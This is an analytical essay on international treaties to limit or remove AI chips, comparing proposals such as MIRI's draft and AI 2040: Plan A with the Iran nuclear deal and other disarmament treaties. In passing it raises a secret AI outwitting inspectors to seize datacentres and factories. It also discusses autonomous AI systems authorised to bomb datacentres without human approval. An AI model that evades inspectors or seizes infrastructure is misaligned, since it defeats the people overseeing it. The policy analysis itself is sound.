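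Rival suppliers could undermine the coalition if China were not part of it. Even if Huawei makes only half of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents given as an upper estimate for 2026, it could replace the hypothetical datacentre's 80,400 chips in less than two months. China is short of chips itself and might not want to sell them, but it might make an exception to win over an American ally. If China joined the agreement, this danger would largely disappear.

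Competition already discourages exporters from setting tough terms. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States must expand AI partnerships in the Gulf and elsewhere to stay ahead of China in computing. An American government that accepts this will be reluctant to demand a right to take chips back, especially if it thinks China would sell without one. The two governments could agree to include this right in all their chip exports, which would stop buyers from using one country's offer to get easier terms from the other. This would be a much smaller step than a treaty on their own chips.

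The use of force is the most troubling part of the plan. A host country would treat an attack on a datacentre as an act of war, even if the attackers warned the staff to leave. The intelligence might be wrong, as it was about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Chips are also easier to move than a nuclear reactor. A government that expected bombing could spread 10,000 servers among warehouses, where they would be less useful for training but much harder to find.

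The threat MIRI relies on would be most believable against a weak, isolated state, which is unlikely to have many chips. The UAE hosts American forces and is building one of the world's largest AI campuses with American companies. An American threat to bomb that campus would be hard to believe, and a Chinese one could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

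## Iran's centrifuges and other treaties that removed existing equipment

In July 2015, Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, in return for relief from economic sanctions. The nuclear deal was with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran had two large enrichment plants at the time, whereas the UAE had none to close when it gave up enrichment in 2009.

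The Iran deal is probably the closest precedent for a treaty that would put AI chips into storage. States have also destroyed missiles, chemical weapons and battleships under treaties, and those cases are a better guide to what would happen if governments agreed to shred chips.

### The centrifuges Iran took out

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce either. Like AI chips, they have legitimate uses, but a government can also use them for a forbidden purpose.

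Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed in July 2015, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. The nuclear deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), let Iran keep enriching at Natanz for ten years with 5,060 machines of its oldest model, the IR-1, under terms set out in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, a plant under a mountain, if they enriched no uranium. These limits cut the installed total by about 68 per cent, but the number enriching uranium by only about half.

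None of the first centrifuges Iran removed had been enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. Chip owners would presumably also start with their idle and outdated chips.

The surplus centrifuges stayed in Iran, in a separate hall at Natanz that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored continuously. Iran also had to store the pipes, valves and electrical equipment that join centrifuges into working groups called cascades, so that it could not easily reconnect the machines. Iran permanently disabled only a few items. At Natanz it removed the rotors from one cascade and injected epoxy resin into the pipework, and at Arak it filled the openings of a reactor vessel with concrete.

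Iran removed 4,112 IR-1 centrifuges from the main hall in the first four weeks, or about 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. It had good reason to hurry, because sanctions relief would begin only after inspectors confirmed the cuts. They did so on 16 January 2016, 90 days after the removals started.

When a working IR-1 failed, Iran could replace it with one from storage once inspectors had confirmed that it was broken. Iran could not make new IR-1s until the stored stock fell to 500. In the three months or so before February 2021, it took 97 spares from storage, which suggests that nearly 8 per cent of the working machines failed each year. That is close to the 9 per cent assumed earlier for heavily used H100s. Iran had about 12,000 IR-1s in storage, enough to last about thirty years at that rate. A chip treaty with the same rule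 would keep capacity steady instead of letting it shrink as chips failed.

### How inspectors checked, and what they could not check

A centrifuge's rotor tubes and bellows, the parts that spin, are among the hardest to make. Iran gave the IAEA a list of all the tubes and bellows it had, and inspectors counted and numbered them and monitored the machines that made new ones. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirms each of these steps, along with the use of electronic seals that transmitted their status and daily access to Natanz on request. In 2021 the IAEA put the yearly cost of monitoring the deal, including its wider inspection rights in Iran, at €9.2 million, about the price of 300 H100 chips when they were released.

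The weak point was the starting figure, because the IAEA had not determined how many centrifuges Iran had ever made, as *Implementation Day Report* (Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini) points out. Inspectors could number every rotor Iran showed them but could not know whether it had shown them all. Iran had built its own machines, so no foreign manufacturer had sales records to compare with the declaration.

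The deal set a timetable for access to suspect sites that Iran had not declared. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access, a joint commission had seven more days to advise them, and Iran then had three days to comply. Decisions needed only five of the commission's eight votes, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil.

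Twenty-four days is a long time for inspectors to wait for access to chips. Uranium leaves traces that they can find long after somebody has moved it, but servers leave nothing comparable. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could also finish two training runs of 10^24 FLOP in 24 days, each the largest that MIRI would allow.

### Breakout time in practice

Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms. The Arms Control Association estimated that the deal lengthened this from two or three months to more than twelve.

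Halving the number of working centrifuges would only have doubled the time Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, to between four and six months. The rest of the gain came from storing idle centrifuges that Iran could have switched on, and from cutting its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. A country that starts with partly enriched uranium has already done much of the enrichment. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trained model, which also saves its owner from starting again. Iran could ship its surplus uranium abroad, but nobody can be sure a country has given up every copy of a model, so a chip treaty would have to rely more on removing chips.

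Albright and colleagues thought twelve months was too optimistic and estimated 7 to 13 months, with the low figure applying if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2ms, a newer model. Iran had 1,008 of these at its main plant, only about a twentieth of its centrifuges. But each was three to five times as efficient as an IR-1, so together they could do the work of 3,000 to 5,000 IR-1s, nearly as much as all the machines the deal allowed to run. Negotiators of a chip treaty would do well to require the destruction of the newest chips, even if they let owners store the rest.

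The same arithmetic applies to a datacentre with 100,000 H100s that has to withdraw 80,000. Suppose the owner stores them on site under seal, and the host government later breaks the seals. If putting the chips back takes as long as taking them out, 100 technicians would need a little under a month. The full cluster could then repeat Grok 4's training run in two months, so the breakout time would be about three months. If the owner had shredded the 80,000 chips instead, the remaining 20,000 would need nearly ten months for the same run.

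### What happened after the United States left

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. American sanctions returned, but Iran kept to its nuclear limits for another year. From May 2019 it abandoned them step by step. It enriched uranium beyond the permitted level that July, restarted enrichment at Fordow in November, and was enriching to 20 per cent by January 2021.

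The storage arrangement outlasted most of the other limits. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that in February 2021 the stored centrifuges were still under continuous monitoring and Iran was still running exactly 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz. It had also begun enriching with 348 IR-2ms. *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021) reports that two months later Iran had installed up to 1,044 IR-2ms. Many of these had probably come from storage, where Iran had put nearly 1,200 IR-2ms under the deal. Seals and cameras gave other governments plenty of warning, but could not stop Iran from taking the machines out.

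On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring equipment. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran has made. Barnett classes a state's refusal to admit inspectors as reversible, but losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse. In Iran, refusing inspectors led to losing track of the hardware in well under two years.

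By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, slightly more than before the deal, and many were of better types. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, had said in July 2024 that Iran's breakout time was one or two weeks. Israel, later joined by the United States, then bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) estimates that the attacks destroyed or disabled all the installed machines, almost 22,000.

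Bombing therefore disabled more centrifuges than the deal had, and much faster. But inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attacks began, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. MIRI's draft would allow members to bomb datacentres as a last resort, and they might likewise destroy the chips they knew about and lose track of the others.

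### Missiles under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Soviet Union accepted the larger loss because both sides would end with none of these missiles, although it also kept thousands of longer-range ones.

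The American and Soviet governments first exchanged detailed lists of their missiles, and in the summer of 1988 each sent inspectors to check the other's sites. The Soviets then blew up most of their larger missiles, while the Americans fired the rocket motors on the ground until they burned out. American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination. Lajoie recalls in *The INF Treaty* that before the first one, his team measured the missile inside its canister to confirm that it was an SS-20, the most important Soviet type. Inspectors watching chips being shredded would need a similar test to detect fakes.

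The treaty also banned the production of new missiles of these types. This was hard to check at the Votkinsk plant, which had made the SS-20 and still made a slightly larger missile that the treaty allowed. American inspectors had to make sure no SS-20 left the plant inside the larger missile, as The Moscow Times (2012) explains, and they stayed at the plant's gates for 13 years. A chip factory that makes phone processors on the same lines as AI chips would present much the same problem.

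Many of the missiles were based in other countries, so Washington and Moscow needed those countries' consent for inspections. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* adds that the treaty did not cover missiles that belonged to allies. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had Soviet-made SS-23s that Moscow had not mentioned in the negotiations. Their governments later chose to destroy them, without INF inspectors. A treaty on American and Chinese chips could leave a similar gap if it had no rules for chips that either country had already sold to its partners.

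The treaty lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile. The dispute concerned a new weapon, and nobody has shown that the Soviet Union kept a secret reserve of SS-20s.

### Chemical weapons: a slow success and a hidden stock

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, obliges its members to destroy all their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members declared. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

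The convention gave members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia did not finish until 2017 and the United States until 7 July 2023. Members had by then extended the American deadline several times (Nayan 2023, *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*). People living near the American depots objected to burning nerve gas there, and Congress made the army develop other methods for the last two sites. The Pentagon had first expected to spend less than $2 billion, but the American programme cost around $40 billion, or well over $1 million a tonne.

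Destroying chips should not cause delays of that kind, because recyclers already shred electronics cheaply and fairly safely. But chips are commercially valuable, so their owners would bear a cost that the owners of chemical weapons did not. Those weapons had no commercial value, and the armies that owned them mostly wanted to be rid of them.

Syria's case shows that destroying all declared stocks proves little about whether a country has undeclared ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped ship these out and destroy them within about a year. But in April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to investigators from the UN and the OPCW. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than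 100 sites beyond those Syria had declared might have been part of the programme.

Destroying 1,300 tonnes of Syria's chemical weapons was still useful, because they could have killed many more people than whatever the Syrian government kept. Removing AI chips would be useful in the same way if too few remained hidden for a dangerous training run. If a few thousand chips were enough for such a run, removing millions of others would be much less reassuring.

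### Battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) gives limits of about 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. To meet them, the five countries had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of old and new ships, about as much as they were allowed to keep.

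The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships each country could keep, with 20 for Britain, 18 for the United States and 10 for Japan, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*. A copy of the text at the National Library of New Zealand lists three ways to dispose of the rest: sinking them, breaking them up, or converting them permanently into targets. In 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, which was three-quarters finished.

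The treaty had no international inspectors. Governments did not need them because a battleship took years to build, in a shipyard that foreign diplomats and journalists could watch. The treaty also limited improvements to the ships that remained. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but most could not change the main guns or side armour. Sanders's moratorium bill, which doesn't define "upgrading" a datacentre, could use a similar rule.

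The Washington Naval Treaty's definition of a capital ship covered new warships above 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches, so navies began to build cruisers right up to those limits. Nvidia similarly designed its H20 chip to fit under American export limits. Later naval treaties restricted cruisers too, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

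Japan had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, partly because it could not afford to outbuild them. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new bases in much of the western Pacific. China might want a comparable concession before it accepted fewer chips than the United States. But Japanese resentment of the unequal ratio grew and helped end the treaty, so a similar bargain with China might not last.

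### How AI chips compare

The table compares these removals with a 90 per cent cut in the world's chips at the end of 2026. The share for the naval treaty is approximate because many of the ships were unfinished.

| Agreement | What states removed | Share of the total | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1.6 million tons of ships | About half | Most within a few years |
| INF Treaty | 2,692 missiles | All | 3 years |
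| Chemical Weapons Convention | 72,304 tonnes | All that members declared | 26 years |
| Iran deal | About 13,000 centrifuges | 68% | 3 months |
| 90% cut in AI chips | 45 million H100-equivalents | 90% | Unknown |

The number of chips alone would not make a large cut impossible. If all 45 million were H100s in servers of eight, and two technicians took an hour to remove each server, about 5,600 technicians could remove them all in a year. Inspectors could not watch each chip as closely as they watched each missile, so they would have to rely on serial numbers and random samples.

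It would be harder to know when all the chips had been found than it was with SS-20 missiles. An SS-20 was more than 16 metres long and needed special vehicles and trained crews, and the United States had watched its bases by satellite for years before the treaty. An H100 fits in a backpack, and 1,000 of them fit in a building that looks much like any other. The initial count of chips therefore has to come mainly from records. These are easier to check for most chips than for Iran's centrifuges, because the companies that made the chips are separate from the companies and governments that would declare them. Huawei's chips, whose production records are in China, are more like the centrifuges.

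States gave up equipment in all four cases, but hardly any of it earned money. Missiles and battleships cost a great deal to maintain, the chemical weapons were obsolete, and Iran's surplus centrifuges were producing little or nothing. Iran also received sanctions relief worth far more to it than the machines. AI chips earn money for private companies every day, so a treaty would have to compensate those companies as well as offer their governments something in return. No earlier disarmament treaty involved equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars to its owners. Iran's experience also suggests that whatever a treaty offers should be hard to take back, since Iran put its centrifuges into storage in exchange for sanctions relief that lasted less than three years.

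For a treaty, the main advantage of chips over centrifuges is that replacements are easier to control. Iran could make centrifuges in its own workshops, and after 2021 inspectors could no longer see how many it was making. Hardly any country could make advanced chips this way. The main exceptions are the United States and China, which both have some advanced factories. A government that expelled inspectors from its own country could not expel them from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

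Rapid obsolescence would help less under a treaty that kept better chips off the market, because old chips would remain useful for as long as it did so. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges were a 1970s design and still worked well enough to make an Iranian bomb a credible threat. A treaty could make use of obsolescence by allowing a few new chips into monitored datacentres and requiring owners to destroy several old ones for each new one. The Iran deal had a similar rule for the years after its first decade. Iran would have had to remove enough IR-1s to offset the capacity of each more efficient centrifuge it started.

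### The argument from past cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy paper, that this history shows such treaties put the countries that obey them at a disadvantage. They expect the United States to obey an AI treaty and China to break it, and they say the Soviet Union had an "extremely poor track record" of compliance. They also say that past treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons covered, while countries that cheated went on learning.

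Plenty of evidence besides the sarin in Syria supports the suspicion. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. That convention had no inspectors. Iran also built its enrichment plants in secret. An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments exposed Fordow in 2009.

But the Iran deal did not go the way Dodge and Hochberg would expect. The United States, the open society, withdrew while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran kept to the limits, and the IAEA continued to confirm this for another year. Iran may have kept some centrifuges off its list, but nobody has shown that it did. No American law or court would have held the United States to the deal, because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. China could reasonably worry that a later American president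 would abandon a chip agreement after China had destroyed its chips.

The INF Treaty is better evidence that inspection can work between enemies. Each side expected the other to cheat, so each insisted on counting the other's missiles and watching their destruction. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles this way. American and Chinese officials could likewise count each other's chips and watch them being shredded.

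Dodge and Hochberg also point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and did too little about it. Better inspectors would not have solved this failure of enforcement. Weak enforcement matters less for a treaty whose members destroy most of their equipment at the start, because they gain much of the benefit before anyone's resolve weakens. They would still need resolve later to stop a country from building new chip factories.

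They object to AI treaties in particular because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". This is a strong argument against relying on checks of how people use chips, but it does not apply to a treaty that reduces the inventory. They say computing capacity is not suited to inspections or ceilings, yet they also want export controls to cover "the chips already in the wild". Officials could hardly enforce those controls without knowing where the chips were.

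The current state of arms control supports their pessimism more than the older cases do. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty bound only those two countries, and China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons or let American inspectors count them.

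However, China has accepted some intrusive inspections as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants around the world, including many in China. These are commercial plants whose products have ordinary uses as well as dangerous ones, so they resemble datacentres more than missile bases do. But the inspectors check what the plants make and do not ask the owners to give up their equipment.

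## AI 2040: Plan A and the US–China talks: slowing AI while keeping the chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would treat datacentres much as the OPCW treats chemical plants, inspecting them but letting owners keep their equipment. In the scenario, the United States and China agree around 2029 to slow AI down and inspect each other's datacentres, and both go on adding chips. Axios' *First look* (2026), the first news report on the plan, describes its aim as delaying superintelligence from 2030, when it would have arrived without the deal, until 2040.

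AI 2040: Plan A recommends this path but does not predict it. Its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours.

### What the two governments would agree

*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes a deal with three parts. First, the US and Chinese governments take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers, and each government sends auditors to the other's factories. Second, they trace existing chips through power use and sales records, and expect to find 98.5 per cent of them. Third, they move these chips into licensed datacentres that the other side may inspect.

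Factories, buyers and datacentres would all have to register, and a buyer would need permission to resell a chip. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that a datacentre used for training would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it was running the code it had declared. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either government halt them at any time. Until the software was ready, the two sides would rely on cruder switches.

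Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, including their safety methods. Customers' conversations would stay private, at least in principle. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek could go on training and selling models below a shared limit on ability, which the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments would pause at models about as capable as the best human experts, and put large numbers of them to work on safety research before allowing anything stronger.

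Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment could be ready in one or two years, which is optimistic compared with CNAS's estimate of two to five years for a system secure against a capable state. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment describes much of the core work as not started or not on track. 80,000 Hours puts the equipment's initial cost at less than $10 billion, under 3 per cent of the lowest estimate for buying out the world's chips at the end of 2026.

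### What would happen to the chips

Plan A moves existing chips but destroys none. Most chips are already in large datacentres, so the moves would mainly affect small owners, as they would under MIRI's draft.

| Chips | While the deal holds | If the deal breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made before the deal | Traced and moved into inspected datacentres | Not meant to be destroyed |
| AI chips made after the deal | Installed in inspected datacentres, mostly abroad | Destroyed |
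| Phones and home computers | No limits unless production roughly doubles | Not affected |

Under the plan, the United States would put its new chips in datacentres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought explains that the chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other government. If China caught the Americans cheating, it would stop sending permission and destroy the sites in Mongolia. The United States could not easily defend them, but its staff could wreck the machines before leaving so that China did not get them. The same would apply to China's sites in Canada. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", and the hope is that neither side would then need to start a war.

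Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage" that would be exempt from this destruction. The reserves would match the balance before the deal, with 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else.

Under the plan, the world's stock of AI chips grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Returning to the pre-deal level would therefore mean destroying about 99 per cent of all AI chips in 2033, and 99.99 per cent in 2040. That cut would be as deep as the one Krueger wants, but the chips to be destroyed have not been made yet. The need for it is also quite likely to arise, since *AI 2040: Plan A* gives the deal about an even chance of collapsing or badly degrading within ten years.

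Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's datacentres to punish a breach of the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American datacentres, China would lose its own in return, along with factories and robots that by then would make up much of the economy. If China did nothing, both sides would keep everything. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but here it would discourage the punishment that is supposed to enforce the deal.

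They would also have to decide quickly. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as many chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. One that would take a year with 2030's chips would take about two weeks with 2033's and less than a day with 2040's. Forethought suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb the datacentres of a country that cheats, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible but a false alarm much more dangerous. False alarms also seem likely, because while radar can detect a missile launch, experts might argue for weeks about whether some piece of AI research broke the rules.

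Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least to begin with. Governments would stop building chips and chip factories, keep the chips and factories they had, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. They could add chips later if this turned out to be a mistake, whereas reversing an early build-up would mean destroying machines that most of the economy depended on. This approach seems to deserve more attention than it has had, because it would avoid both the cost of removing today's chips and the danger of adding many more.

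### Why the authors want to keep the chips

The economic reason for keeping the chips is that people could go on using AI and owners would keep their investment. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and Americans receive a share of the proceeds as a dividend. Few economists would forecast such rapid growth. But even with ordinary growth, a deal that leaves the chips running would cost companies and voters much less than one that destroys them, so governments should find it easier to accept.

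Chips are also useful for making AI safer. AI 2040: Plan A proposes running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers on the problem of getting AI to do reliably what people intend. It also predicts that some safer designs will need more computing. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning in readable words is easier to monitor than one that reasons in strings of numbers, but it may take more chips to reach the same ability. With plenty of chips and no race, companies could use the safer designs even if they needed more computing.

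AI 2040: Plan A also gives a security reason for favouring progress through chips over progress through better training methods, if AI has to progress at all during the deal. Inspectors can guard chips, and nobody can copy them, but anyone who learns of a better training method can use it in secret.

Alexander's main argument for letting AI progress at all is that agreements between rivals do not last, and he cites New START and the Iran deal. If the pause will probably end within a decade or two, the parties need to have achieved something by then. One co-author guesses that a well-run decade under Plan A would have a 95 per cent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50 per cent for a decade of plain limits on computing and 20 per cent for no slowdown. Kokotajlo is gloomier, and sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. Nobody can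 test these numbers, but the first set shows that even a supporter of Plan A thinks crude limits would be much better than nothing.

The authors are not firmly against removal either. One critic asked why governments with enough resolve for Plan A would not destroy much of the existing chip stock, the chip factories and their equipment, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden cluster would matter more in a world with few other chips.

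The arithmetic supports that worry. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. A secret project with 500,000 of them would have 0.25 per cent as many as everyone else. If the treaty had destroyed 90 per cent of the declared chips, the project would have about 2.5 per cent as many, and after a 99 per cent cut, about 25 per cent. On the other hand, a secret AI that outwitted the inspectors in Plan A's world could try to take over enormous datacentres and factories full of robots, and it would have much less to take over in a world without them.

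### The chance that a secret project would succeed

In one branch of the scenario, China signs the deal and starts a secret AI project anyway. To win, the project must stay hidden and still overtake the companies under inspection. AI 2040: Plan A puts the chance of this below 10 per cent, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, and concludes that cheating would not be worth China's while.

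The estimate assumes that the project has the 500,000 H100-equivalents just mentioned. In a comment below Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the debate, one of Plan A's authors says that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The estimate also assumes that the project could not secretly use the best legal models for its research, because inspectors would notice, and that most progress elsewhere would come from adding chips, which would not help the project. Finally, it assumes that nobody would discover a radically better method that worked on a small number of chips. The author says such discoveries have been rare.

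With 500,000 H100s, the project could still repeat Grok 4's training run in 12 days. The argument is that it would be too slow to catch up, not that it would be too small to train powerful models. It would also struggle to replace broken chips. At failure rates of 3 to 9 per cent a year, between a third and three-quarters of its chips would still be working by 2040.

Plan A's weakest assumption is probably that inspectors could find all but 1.5 per cent of the chips. Greenblatt's critics doubt that spies could estimate the number even to within 5 per cent. If inspectors missed 5 per cent of 200 million chips, 10 million would be unaccounted for, 20 times what the secret project is supposed to have. No single project would get all of those, but it might get several times more than Plan A allows for. Another Plan A author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close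 enough to wreck it, at around 20 per cent.

### Whether a deal that can be checked can be agreed

Friedman's main objection is that *AI 2040: Plan A* works out how to check a deal without showing that both countries would want it. The Americans and the Chinese could both fear AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. The deal would give China access to American training methods and time to catch up, which would make it hard to sell in Washington. If the terms preserved the American lead, Beijing would see them as a way of holding China down.

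Forethought's figures support his claim. In them, China's share of the world's AI chips would rise from 8 per cent before the deal to 20 per cent in 2040, while the American share would fall from 80 to 35 per cent.

Friedman also thinks the plan gives each country strengths that belong to the other. The American president directs private companies as a Chinese leader might, with little trouble from Congress or the courts, and China opens itself to independent auditors. Canada and Mongolia appear mostly as convenient sites. This is a serious gap, because the plan needs their consent and neither country has an obvious reason to invite an attack on its soil.

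Mowshowitz replies that political deals often look impossible until a crisis makes them necessary, and gives the Covid lockdowns and cash payments as examples. That is true, but governments could adopt those measures in their own countries without a rival's agreement.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling disputes over the rules, short of the two countries destroying each other's datacentres. Its example is an episode in the plan set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents shout at each other over the phone until the Chinese side gives in. The essay asks whether the plan's authors want "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of them answered that even a deal without such a procedure would improve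 on the present, and invited better ideas. MIRI's draft does have a procedure, but since it lets either power veto any decision, the two presidents might well still have to settle such a dispute themselves.

### Who gains from a slowdown

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that because China is behind, any deal that slows the Americans helps it. China could sign, cheat a little, and come out ahead even if its secret project failed. The estimate of 10 per cent doesn't account for this benefit.

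The commenter seems partly right. The 10 per cent is the chance that a secret project would win, and a government might start one merely as insurance in case the Americans were cheating too. But the commenter assumes that China would lose little if it were caught. Under Plan A it could lose its new datacentres and most of what it had gained from the deal.

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes China's position as an advantage, because the side that is falling behind has more reason to sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China is falling behind. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not believe an eight-month lead could be decisive.

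Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also says this order may be better. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. If he is right, a US slowdown would help China less than the commenter fears.

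One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing for customers and 20 per cent for research. At OpenAI in 2025, the rule would have cut the computing not used for customers from about 850,000 H100-equivalents to 340,000 without removing any chips. But OpenAI could have made up the difference by buying more chips, so the rule would also need a limit on total computing.

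### Home computers and private conversations

Some of the loudest critics of Plan A said it would create a police state in which people needed a licence for a laptop. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan leaves existing phones and computers alone. Training one frontier model on these devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could arrange in secret.

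Limits on consumer devices would apply only if production was on course to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments would then either make manufacturers trade permits for a limited amount of computing, which would act like a tax on buyers, or require them to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

The essay also argues that the Trump administration imposed many similar controls in January 2026 and nobody called them dystopian. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because those controls apply to chips sold to China, while Plan A would apply its rules to American companies at home.

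The complaint about datacentres is stronger than the one about home computing. If most people work, study and campaign for office with the help of AI, whoever can read what passes through the datacentres can read nearly everything. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan would give inspectors physical access to this traffic. The plan would guarantee consumers full privacy on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about an eighth of what OpenAI alone used for inference in 2025, although better methods would let each chip do more. It would also ban new models that anyone can download, so people could not avoid the inspectors by running a strong new model on their own machines.

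The author who replied said the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on downloadable models. That would remove much of the objection. But a secret project could then start from the latest published model instead of training its own, so the estimate of its chances would have to go up.

### Inspectors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes a much simpler scheme called "whole-lab inspection", in which the US and China would each send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and published the paper in AI Frontiers in August.

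The inspectors could read the companies' messages, code and records of what their chips were doing, but could not change anything. Much of the evidence already exists, because many companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could question staff, walk around the datacentres, and have AI systems search the records for anything suspicious. They would look first at the jobs using the most computing and check whether AI systems were doing AI research by themselves. They could also check whether companies were obeying limits on the later stages of training, in which a model is taught particular skills after its initial training.

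This approach would not require moving any chips or inventing new monitoring equipment. But each country's inspectors would see the other's secret methods. Choussat and Khoja think this matters less than it seems because spies can already steal most of those methods. American companies would probably disagree, and so might the officials trying to stop China from copying American models.

The scheme suits a small number of large companies, where most of the dangerous work happens, better than a state project outside them. Choussat and Khoja are confident that sales records, satellite images and electricity use would reveal any large state project, but smuggled chips and small datacentres would be hard to find, as in every other proposal.

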